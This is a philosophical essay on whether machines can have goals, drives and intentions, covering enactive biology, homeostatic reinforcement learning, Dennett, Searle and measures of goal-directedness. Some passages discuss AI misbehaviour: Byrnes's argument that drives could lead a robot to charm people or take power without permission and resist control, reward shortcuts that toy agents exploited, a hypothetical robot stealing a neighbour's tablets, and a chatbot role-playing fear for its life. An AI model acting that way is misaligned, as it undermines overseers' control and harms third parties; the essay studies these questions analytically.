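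Di Paolo's argument against goals in present-day machines has two main steps. To have a goal of its own, a system must be able to do well or badly, and it can do so only if its existence is at stake in what it does. The second step is the controversial one. Its best support is that plants, animals and people are the only clear cases we have of things that can do well or badly, and all of them can die. But they also share an evolutionary history and a chemistry, so the cases alone don't show which shared feature makes them able to do well or badly.

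López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, complain that researchers often treat several properties as one. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates the structures it depends on, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. To be an agent, it must also anticipate what may happen and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in advance. Their fourth property is open-endedness, which a system has if it can rebuild the standards and abilities on which its future survival depends. A bacterium might have some of these properties but not all.

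López-Díaz and Gershenson also explain why stable behaviour is too weak a test of agency. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show it, but only the cell's standard for what counts as working comes from the system itself. On their definition, a chess program has no goals, because checkmate does nothing to keep the program in existence, though it does have a goal in the minimal sense that a thermostat has one. This part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "goal", and the choice of definition doesn't change how likely the program is to win. López-Díaz and Gershenson also doubt that an internal source of purpose is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

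### Jaeger and Boden on machines that don't care

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies the biological view to software. On this view, an organism's first goal is to stay alive. Nobody gave it that goal, and it can pursue the goal without thinking, as a bacterium does. People give an algorithm its instructions, data and objective, though they may specify the objective very loosely, as when they train a language model to complete text. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and can choose between tasks without human intervention, but he denies that they ever act on their own behalf, so he thinks "AI agent" is a misnomer.

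Jaeger gives two further reasons. In an organism, the code and the body are inseparable, whereas engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different hardware. Organisms also face many vague and badly defined problems, while an algorithm works with data that somebody has already put into a definite form. Jaeger uses these points mainly to predict that algorithms will never match the general intelligence of living things. The argument about goals doesn't depend on that prediction, because a very capable machine might still have nothing at stake.

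Jaeger is probably wrong to put so much weight on where a goal comes from. What the system stands to lose seems to matter more. Suppose chemists assembled a living bacterium from scratch, which nobody can yet do, and designed it to eat spilled oil. Its purpose would come entirely from them, but it would starve without oil, so oil would matter to it as much as sugar matters to a natural bacterium. If a thermostat came together by accident, its setting would still make no difference to how well it was doing.

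A goal set from outside can also guide behaviour. A new saleswoman gets her targets from a manager and works hard to meet them. Jaeger could fairly reply that she does so for reasons of her own, such as her pay, and that an algorithm has no such reasons. But that reply depends on what she has at stake, not on who set the target.

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, gave the best-known popular version of the view. In *Robot says*, she recalls John Marcher, the hero of a Henry James story, who discovers too late that nobody ever really mattered to him. She thinks that nothing matters to AI systems either. People often asked her whether robots would take over society, according to The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), and she answered that they "certainly won't want to", because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling".

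Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions* summarises her reasons. Living creatures have needs such as food, shelter and sleep, and hormones and other chemical mechanisms that help to meet them. Machines have neither, and get their goals from people. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig agrees with her about existing computers but not about all possible ones. He says that if biological mechanisms can give rise to experience, a nonhuman system might have some form of it too, though this would be hard to verify.

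Boden also accused Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who expects advanced AI systems to protect themselves, of begging the question by assuming that such systems could be highly motivated. *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), a blogger's response to her essay, makes the same complaint about Boden and asks on what grounds she can rule out needs in a future machine. The blogger has a point. We can observe that no present computer has needs, but the claim that none ever could requires a separate argument.

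Boden's argument has another weak point, since her premise is about caring and her conclusion is about behaviour. By her own account, Marcher was helpful and considerate to his companion May Bartram for years, although she never really mattered to him. If someone can be dutiful for years without caring, a machine might do other things for years without caring. The comparison is imperfect because Marcher did care about his own supposed destiny, but a chess program will take an opponent's queen without caring about anything.

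Suri suggests that feeling may accompany motivated action without causing it, which is a more direct reply to Boden. On this view, a machine would count as motivated if it chose the kind of action the situation called for and pursued it with the right intensity. He doubts that current systems regulate themselves this well. His argument does not answer Jonas's point about need, because a hungry creature's behaviour still serves a body that must eat.

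### Di Paolo's free artifact

Di Paolo thinks things could matter to a machine that isn't made of flesh. He told Quanta Magazine that one could imagine a "free artifact", a manufactured thing about as free as an animal. It would need a body, though not necessarily a humanlike one. Its parts would depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside world. Because the whole arrangement could fail at any time, the artifact would have a stake in getting things right.

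Di Paolo gave the example of a robot whose skills fade if it stops practising and which overheats if it practises too much. It must therefore manage its temperature and energy while keeping up the skills it uses to restore them. Such a robot might respond to a request by asking whether the job could wait until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too dangerous.

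Today's language models are not like this. A model's answers do not build or repair the model, and a wrong answer does not make it fall apart. Similarly, an empty cabinet is bad for the person with high blood pressure, but it does not change the medicine robot's condition.

On this view, having goals requires a thing to maintain itself against the risk of breaking down, but it doesn't require carbon chemistry. Jaeger is more doubtful about machines and expects that if anyone creates a general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. But if Di Paolo is right, some robots could have needs, so premise 2 cannot hold for every possible robot and would rule out only those without needs.

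### Is survival just one goal among others?

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject the requirement that a thing be alive or have needs to have a goal. They think a motivated agent must know its current state and a desired state, and rank states as better or worse. The ranking must be grounded, meaning connected to something outside the agent's own symbols. A body can provide this connection, but so could feedback from people or from a digital environment. They argue that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". The fact that all the intelligent agents we know of are organisms doesn't show that every intelligent agent must be one.

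A defender of Jonas would say that survival is special because it makes other things good or bad for the organism, and that a ranking supplied by engineers only records what is good for the engineers. Ma and Narayanan don't need to deny this, because they allow that an uncaring algorithm that only does as it is told could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They and Boden could therefore both be right, in which case a machine could pursue a difficult goal for a long time while nothing mattered to it.

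Ma and Narayanan illustrate their view with an imaginary language-model agent that has to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and asks a cooperative human to do tasks such as transferring payments. It might sell bug fixes, compare earnings from different kinds of work and do more of whatever paid best. They assume that computing power and energy cost it practically nothing, so the agent doesn't need the money to keep running.

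It would be easy to make an AI agent's existence depend on what it does. Suppose it had to pay for its server out of its earnings, and the hosting company deleted it after one missed payment. Di Paolo could object that deletion is only a penalty that people have attached to the task, and that the agent's earnings don't rebuild its parts. A backup copy would also undo the deletion. Still, the agent is closer to having something at stake than a chess program is, and Di Paolo's theory doesn't make clear how much dependence of this kind is enough.

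A different objection is that people can have goals that work against their own survival. Bobby Sands, a member of the Irish Republican Army, died in prison in 1981 after sixty-six days on hunger strike. He had a drive to eat and a political goal that required him not to, and he acted on the goal.

Jaeger argues in a footnote that natural selection can explain most self-sacrifice, because most organisms that sacrifice themselves benefit their offspring, relatives or other members of their species. He treats human suicide as a real exception, but says that people must make a considerable effort to overcome the instinct to survive. Both points are reasonable, but natural selection explains how a disposition arose, and Sands's goal in starving himself was not to spread his genes.

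Supporters of the enactive approach can give a better answer. They can say that a creature must be alive and vulnerable before anything matters to it, but that it can then form goals that have little to do with staying alive. Sands is then no counterexample, since he was a living man with a great deal to lose. This answer saves the theory but weakens its use in the argument about robots. If a goal can direct a person's behaviour against every need of his body, it is harder to see why something must have needs for a goal to direct its behaviour. People who hold that a machine's goals are real only in a different sense still have to explain what difference that makes to its behaviour.

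### Giving a machine a drive

Engineers and neuroscientists can also study the question by building something like a need into a machine and observing what changes. The standard method is homeostatic reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer chooses what to reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that most reinforcement learning theories don't explain why food is rewarding to an animal. They also don't explain why a meal is worth less to an animal that has just eaten.

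Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by its effect on the body. Each regulated quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point, the level at which the body works best. The drive is the distance between the current level and the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces that distance. For one quantity with level H and set point H\*, this gives

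drive D = |H\* − H|

reward = D before the action − D after it.

The formula gives a precise form to Hull's idea of drive reduction, to which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) traces it.

Suppose an animal's energy level is 6 and its set point is 10, so its drive is 4. Each meal adds 3 to the level and is scored by how much it reduces the drive. The first meal raises the level to 9 and lowers the drive to 1, so it scores 3. The second raises the level to 12, which is 2 above the set point, so the drive rises to 2 and the meal scores minus 1. The table compares these scores with a fixed score of 3 for every meal.

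| Meals eaten | Energy level | Drive | Reward for the last meal | Total homeostatic reward | Total plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | −3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 8 | −3 | −4 | 12 |

An agent that maximises the homeostatic reward stops after one meal unless it can find a smaller one, while one that maximises the plain score never has a reason to stop. The total homeostatic reward equals the starting drive minus the final drive, because the steps in between cancel out, so here it can never exceed 4, however long the agent goes on.

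The cancelling also creates a problem, because an animal that starved from 6 down to 2 and then ate its way up to 10 would earn −4 + 8 = 4, the same total as an animal that went straight from 6 to 10. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, removes the tie. If a reward one step later counts for only 90% as much, the detour earns −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2, while the direct route still earns 4. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, within their model, seeking rewards also keeps an animal's body stable.

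An ordinary appetite has this kind of limit. A hungry man may steal a loaf of bread, but his hunger gives him no reason to steal a hundred. A goal without a drive may have no such limit. If the medicine robot earned a point for every box it put in the cabinet, it would have a reason to keep collecting boxes after the cabinet held more than anyone could use. A lack of appetite could therefore make a machine more dangerous in this respect, contrary to the argument about robots and harm.

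But the limit comes from the shape of the reward, and engineers can give a reward of the same shape to a machine with no body to look after. They could score the robot on how close the number of tablets in the cabinet stays to thirty, so that a thirty-first tablet would lower its score. This would limit how many tablets the robot took, but not how it got them. If only twenty-four were left, it would still gain by taking six from the neighbour, just as the hungry man gains by stealing one loaf.

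*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* argues for giving AI systems several goals of this limited kind at once, so that no single goal dominates. One way to balance them is to square each need's distance from its set point and add the results. If one need is 3 units from its set point and another is 1 unit away, the combined drive is 9 + 1 = 10. Moving the first need one unit closer lowers the drive to 4 + 1 = 5, for a reward of 5, while moving the second one unit closer lowers it to 9, for a reward of 1. An agent with this reward usually does best to work on the need furthest from its set point.

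### Do built-in limits work?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to such limits when given them in words. The models had to do simple tasks over many steps, such as holding a quantity near a target, balancing several quantities or harvesting a resource without exhausting it. They clearly understood their objectives and often did well for a long time, but then tended to ignore the target and keep increasing the quantity, or to pursue one objective and neglect the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose thought the errors were too systematic to be mere confusion. *Notable utility monster like LLM failure modes*, their summary of the experiments, adds that the failures came long before the models had filled their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

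The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small systems from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The results also concern targets given as instructions, which differ from drives because a hungry animal does not have to remember that it is supposed to stop eating.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) designed a reward that limited how much programs could gain by relieving artificial needs. He trained small programs, not language models, to find a key in a simple grid world, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each program had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. The needs grew over time, and the drive was the sum of their squares. Each need began at 0.5, so the starting drive was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and a program could earn at most 0.75 from relieving its needs in one attempt. Reaching the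 goal earned a separate reward of up to 1.

Metoyer then gave some of the programs an extra action that set all three needs to zero, much as a drug might remove hunger without providing food. Only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, none of 20 runs learned the task with the action, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

These programs failed even though they could have earned more reward by reaching the goal. A program that used the shortcut once or twice and then reached the goal could have earned at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked, while one that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. The learning algorithm didn't find the better strategy, and most of the programs were still choosing their actions almost at random when training ended. In the first grid world, subtracting 0.1 from the reward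 for each use of the shortcut restored the task in every run that included this penalty. These are toy experiments, but they show that a ceiling on the reward doesn't guarantee that a machine will satisfy its needs in the way its designer intended.

### Vulnerable robots and LeCun's intrinsic cost

A number in a program is still not the kind of need that Jonas had in mind, because nothing happens to the program if the number goes up. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who treated Elliot, proposed building robots from soft materials, with sensors throughout the body to register damage and strain. The robots would have to regulate their own condition to keep working, as animals do. Man and Damasio thought this might give a machine a source of motivation and something equivalent to feelings, so that it could care about what it did. They accepted much of the biological view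 and treated needs as something engineers could design into a machine.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, also put drives into his design for autonomous machines. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a module that predicts the results of possible actions. Another module, the intrinsic cost, measures the machine's immediate "discomfort", and a third learns to predict future discomfort. The machine then chooses the actions that should keep its discomfort lowest over the long run. Engineers fix the intrinsic cost in advance, and learning can't alter it.

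In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes LeCun's suggestions for what to build into a machine. For a robot, "pain" might register excessive force or heat, and "hunger" a low battery. LeCun also suggested a drive to explore, a liking for human company and praise, and a dislike of human pain. He concluded that such machines would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions.

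By Di Paolo's standard, penalising a robot for a low battery is still a poor imitation of hunger. An engineer could reverse the penalty so that it applied to a full battery, and the robot would then act to keep its battery empty. An animal wired like that would soon die, whereas someone could correct the robot's code and recharge it. But the penalty would direct the robot's behaviour whether or not the robot had anything to lose.

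Byrnes thinks such drives could make a robot harder to control. A robot that avoids low charge and realizes that people might not recharge it has a reason to charm them into doing so, or to find a power supply it can use without permission. He argues that leaving out a drive like hunger wouldn't be enough, because many other goals would also give a machine reasons to resist control.

Byrnes is no more confident about the friendly drives. Suppose engineers trained a scoring program to recognise happy, grateful people and built it into the robot. The robot might get its best score from people strapped to beds and so full of heroin that they constantly thanked it. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this kind, though not necessarily this one, would be pretty likely. He thinks nobody yet knows how to write a cost function that reliably rules such failures out. He also notes that psychopaths have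 hunger, pain and curiosity like everyone else, and these don't make them kind.

LeCun is much less worried. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he co-wrote for Scientific American, argues that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world. Whether that is true of machines built to his own design depends on which drives the engineers choose and what the machines learn to do to satisfy them.

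## When does goal-directed behaviour count as genuine intention?

A robot can act purposefully with or without something like a drive. The medicine robot waits until the neighbour goes out, tries her back door and comes home with the tablets. Most people watching would say that it meant to get them. A sceptic can agree with all of this and still deny that the robot intended anything, just as we deny that a river intends to reach the sea. To settle the matter, we need to know what an intention requires beyond the right movements.

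### Purpose as feedback

In an early answer to this question, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful when we can interpret it as directed towards a goal. By a goal they mean a final condition in which a thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. This short paper grew out of weapons research. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried during the Second World War to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They then wrote the paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

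People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands have no final position to reach. A gun serves its user's purpose, but it can also fire at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose in the sense used in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), because signals from the ship correct its course. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that a gap between the torpedo's course and the ship's position causes a correction that reduces the gap.

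Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that voluntary human action works in the same way. Someone who reaches for a glass of water chooses to drink but doesn't choose which muscles to tighten. People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, may swing the glass too far one way and then too far the other until the water spills. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects will miss its target in much the same way. Rosenblueth and his colleagues concluded that the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and organisms, even though they are made of different materials.

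Their definition requires another object for the behaviour to be directed at, but people often pursue things that don't exist. Explorers died looking for El Dorado. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. The cat is plainly after a mouse, yet no mouse is sending it signals. Similarly, the medicine robot will still cross the garden to fetch tablets if the neighbour swallowed her last one this morning.

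We can explain the robot's trip only by supposing that something inside it wrongly represents tablets as being in the bathroom. Philosophers call this property of being about something "intentionality". Despite the similar name, it isn't limited to intentions, since a belief about Peru or a fear of spiders also has it. An intention is always an intention to do or get something, so a robot whose internal states were about nothing could not intend anything. We can't tell from feedback alone when a state is about something.

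### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what an object will do. We can work from its physical make-up (the physical stance), from what somebody designed it to do (the design stance), or from the beliefs and desires we would expect it to have (the intentional stance). The third is the most useful to a person playing against a chess computer, who can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then ask what a sensible player would do next. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

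One objection is that this standard counts everything as having intentions. We could say that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the lecture hall, and nothing it did would prove us wrong. Dennett answered that this tells us nothing new about the lectern. Describing a thermostat in terms of wants and beliefs tells us a little more, and describing the medicine robot that way tells us a lot. If we know only that the robot wants a full cabinet and believes the pharmacy is shut, we can predict that it will try next door, then look elsewhere if that door is locked.

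Critics took Dennett to be saying that beliefs are useful fictions. He replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every detail. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple fixed rule. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. It is much quicker to say that a glider will hit a certain block in forty steps than to work out the state of every cell at every step, and this is true whether or not anyone notices. Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. If they did not know that he was buying shares, they would miss that he could have placed the same order by phone, by letter or with a nod.

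Ned Block raised a harder objection. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour or so and looks up what to type next. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. Dennett answered that nobody could build it, because the list would need more entries than there are particles in the universe, so anything that really behaves this well must be doing something cleverer inside. This makes behaviour very good evidence of intention, but it doesn't show that intention consists only of the right behaviour.

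### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle, Dennett's best-known opponent, thought that a computer could behave perfectly and still mean nothing. Müller sets out Searle's argument in *Philosophy of AI*. Searle imagines himself in a closed room with a book of rules for handling symbols. He receives papers with Chinese writing and, by following the rules, sends out sensible Chinese answers without understanding a word. A computer also only manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

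Some critics suggested turning the room into a robot by connecting it to cameras and motors. Searle answered that the camera's signals would just be more meaningless symbols to him. Müller thinks a computer doesn't really follow rules and is only built to act in accordance with them. But he adds that every physical computer also has causal powers, such as the power to turn on the lights. The medicine robot can likewise carry off a box of tablets. Even if Searle is right, he has shown only that the robot's symbols would not mean "tablets" to the robot.

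Searle distinguished original from derived intentionality to explain how those symbols can mean anything. A shopping list is about milk only because the person who wrote it was thinking of milk. The list's intentionality is derived from hers, which is original. A lawn has neither kind, and calling it thirsty is only a manner of speaking. On Searle's view, a line in the medicine robot's memory is about tablets because its engineers read it that way.

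Dennett replied in 1987 with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to look after your capsule until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with rivals, including other people's robots, in ways you can't foresee. On Searle's view, all its goals derive from yours, however cleverly it pursues them. Dennett compared the robot to us, drawing on Richard Dawkins's claim that our bodies are survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because it was built to serve something else, Dennett said, ours are derived too, and nobody has original purposes.

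An obvious objection to Dennett's comparison is that natural selection has no mind. A list borrows its meaning from a writer who meant something, but evolution never meant anything, so we can't have borrowed our purposes from it. This is a good objection, but it does little to show that machines can't have purposes of their own. If human purposes came from a process that had none, a purpose need not come from an earlier mind. A training algorithm doesn't understand what it produces either, so it might also produce something with its own purposes.

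Searle would have denied this on other grounds. He thought that brains have causal powers that a program lacks, and that an unconscious state is intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. His case against the robot rests on its lack of consciousness, not on who made it.

### Functions, rewards and feelings

Ruth Millikan has tried to explain aboutness without consciousness, using biological function. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is why past hearts were reproduced. Millikan applies the same idea to brain states. When a small dark object moves past a frog, a state in the frog's brain makes it snap. Snapping at such objects fed the frog's ancestors, so we can say that the state has the function of getting food and that a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. This also accounts for the empty mousehole, because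 a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as most sperm do.

Training resembles natural selection in that the algorithm keeps whatever changes led to high scores. If training kept a pattern inside the medicine robot because it led to full cabinets, filling cabinets is arguably that pattern's function, even though no engineer wrote the pattern or knows where it is.

Fred Dretske thought the relevant history had to be the individual's own. In his view, a creature acts for a reason when an internal state causes a movement *because* of what the state indicates. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and switches on the heating, but an engineer put it there to do that, so the reason is the engineer's. When a rat learns that a tone means food, its own experience connects the tone to the movement. A robot that learns while operating is more like the rat. A robot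 that leaves the factory with a finished policy copied into it has learned nothing itself, though Millikan could say that the copy inherits its function, as a baby's heart does.

One common objection to such theories is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of Davidson, which walks home and greets his friends. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's theory it has no functions and, at first, no beliefs or desires. She accepts this result, but many philosophers find it hard to believe. On her theory, two robots with identical programs would also differ in whether they have genuine intentions if one program came from training and the other from an accident.

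The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has used Millikan's theory to argue that the words of language models have real meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if they do, the model may not connect its words with the world *intentionally*, so their meaning can't justify crediting it with a mind. This is a fair reply about words, but Millikan's account of the frog is about the states that guide the frog's behaviour, and these are closer to what intention requires.

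Timothy Schroeder's theory identifies desire with a form of reward-based learning, which at first seems to suggest that machines could have desires. In animals, the neurotransmitter dopamine seems to signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and this signal changes what the animal does next time. Many reinforcement learning programs calculate almost the same quantity. On Schroeder's account, wanting a full cabinet roughly means representing a full cabinet in a way that drives this learning signal.

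But engineers often switch learning off once training is over. By this theory, the robot then wants nothing because it has no learning signal, although it still goes next door for the tablets exactly as it did the day before. The theory also has trouble during training, because the simulator may work out the score without the robot's own program representing the full cabinet as a reward. The theory may be right about people and still classify robots in a way that doesn't help predict what they do.

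Galen Strawson argues that desire requires feeling. His best support is a thought experiment about the Weather Watchers, creatures who are rooted to the ground and can't do anything, but who care about the weather and hope for sunshine. If such creatures are possible, a desire doesn't have to be a disposition to act. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* instead adopts the action-based theory, on which someone can have a desire without feeling it. Ordinary speech supports this, since we say that a sleeping woman wants her children to be happy.

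Strawson can answer that the sleeping woman is at least capable of feeling something about her children. The medicine robot may not be, and there is no agreed test for finding out. If desire has to be felt, watching the robot fetch tablets, however often, won't show whether it wants them.

### Attempts to measure goals and intentions

Some researchers have tried to replace these arguments with definitions precise enough to calculate. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) examined the inner workings of very simple artificial creatures called animats. Each had a network of at most eight elements and lived in a small digital world with falling blocks. It scored by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. After 60,000 generations of simulated evolution, 13 of 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

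Albantakis compared two of these perfect animats. In one, signals ran straight through the network from sensors to motors. In the other, two internal elements also influenced each other. An observer could say that both try to catch small blocks, but she argues that only the second contains a unit with its own boundary. She bases this on Φ, a measure from integrated information theory, which is a contested theory of consciousness. Φ is roughly the information a system loses when it is cut in the least damaging place. The first network has a Φ of zero, so in her view it contains no single thing that could have a goal.

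Albantakis claims only that the second animat meets one condition for having goals, not that it has them. Harder tasks favoured more integrated networks, but she accepts that a large enough straight-through network could in principle do any task. Two robots could therefore behave identically even though only one meets her condition.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention with which an agent acts, which is narrower than the future-directed planning that Bratman described. An agent that does *a* intends an outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would have been just as good for it, had *a′* been guaranteed to bring about *o* as well:

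value of *a* ≤ value of *a′* with *o* guaranteed.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he could get the money without the fire, he would have no reason to light it, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

Suppose a full cabinet has a value of 10 for the medicine robot and the trip next door has a value of -1. Going is then worth 9, and staying at home is worth 0. The table shows how the value of staying at home changes if we guarantee one outcome at a time.

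| Outcome guaranteed if the robot stays at home | Value of staying | Does the robot intend this outcome by going? |
|---|---|---|
| The cabinet is full | 10 | Yes |
| The robot has the neighbour's tablets in its hand | 10 | Yes |
| The neighbour has no tablets | 0 | No |

The robot intends to take the tablets as a means of filling the cabinet, but it doesn't intend the neighbour to go without. This matches the case of the man at the poisoned pump, who doesn't want anyone to die. The full definition has extra conditions for agents who act for several reasons, such as a woman who gives to charity partly to help, partly to impress her friends and partly for the tax deduction.

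Since we can seldom look up what a machine values, Ward and his co-authors also give a behavioural test, which is to bring about the outcome by other means and see whether the machine changes course. They apply it to a program trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it kept running right, so it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

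Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, and stopped hinting when the user said the word unprompted. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. They also admit that a very broad range of systems can count as having intentions under the behavioural test. A thermostat probably would, since it switches off the boiler if someone else heats the room.

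MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's stance into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is

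0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as unlikely to be accidental.

The score adds up over decisions, so a thermostat that made a thousand correct on-or-off choices could score as much as 693, but it doesn't have a thousand times as much of a mind as the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, and warn that it depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. If we leave out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

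Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They put the mouse in a maze with no cheese, where searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. This is similar to the example of the cat at the empty mousehole, and the measure does give the mouse a score of zero. But if zero means only that we have no evidence, we can get some by moving the mouse to a maze with cheese.

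Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The medicine robot's goal might be a full cabinet, a healthy owner or merely a sensor that reads "full". Experiments can rule out some of these. If we taped a photograph of a full shelf in front of the sensor and the robot stayed at home, we would know that its goal wasn't its owner's health. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. AlphaZero arranges pieces into winning positions but never tries to persuade anyone to play, so it doesn't have the broader goal of winning chess matches.

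No set of experiments would rule out every alternative, but that is true of people as well. We can always ask whether the burglar wanted the jewellery, the money or an end to his debts, and we don't conclude that his intention exists only in an observer's interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point, which is that the calculations quickly become unmanageable once two mice respond to each other, as AI agents often do. They also trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a second program could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. That result is evidence against one crude way of looking for goals, but the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial.

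Later work tries to combine several kinds of evidence. Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a language model can do, then ask how much of that ability it uses for a given task, so that they don't mistake a lack of ability for a lack of goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's surroundings, gives it several goals at once and examines its internal representations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred what models believed and used this to predict their outputs. The predictions worked well for highly capable models and generally improved with capability. This is the sort of evidence Dennett asked for, though his stance requires attributing desires as well as beliefs.

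### Do language models only play a part?

Language models are a special case because they learn from text in which people often write about what they want and intend. A model can therefore write like someone with a plan whether or not it has one. After warning researchers against casual use of words like "believes" and "intends", Murray Shanahan proposed in 2023, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On their account, the chatbot produces what a character would plausibly say next, and the beliefs and desires belong to that character.

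"Role play with large language models" compares how a person and a chatbot play twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. According to the paper, the model maintains many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

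An actor who plays a murderer has intentions of his own, such as getting through the performance and collecting his pay. Shanahan and his co-authors doubt that a chatbot has comparable intentions behind the roles it plays, but they don't find this reassuring. A chatbot playing a character who fears for its life could do real damage if it had access to email or a bank account, just as an actor could with a real knife.

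Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think that some systems built on language models have beliefs and desires. They focus on language agents, which store observations, goals and plans as sentences and consult them before acting. In one experiment, researchers at Stanford ran 25 such agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited others, some of which passed on the news and turned up at the right time.

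*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies the main theories of belief and desire to language agents. Jerry Fodor held that to believe or want something is to have a sentence-like representation that plays the right causal role in the mind, and language agents store actual sentences that play this role. They also have the dispositions that behavioural theories require, and we can predict what they will do from their recorded beliefs and goals. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which requires beliefs and desires to work the way the science of the human mind finds they do, and language agents may be too different from us internally to qualify.

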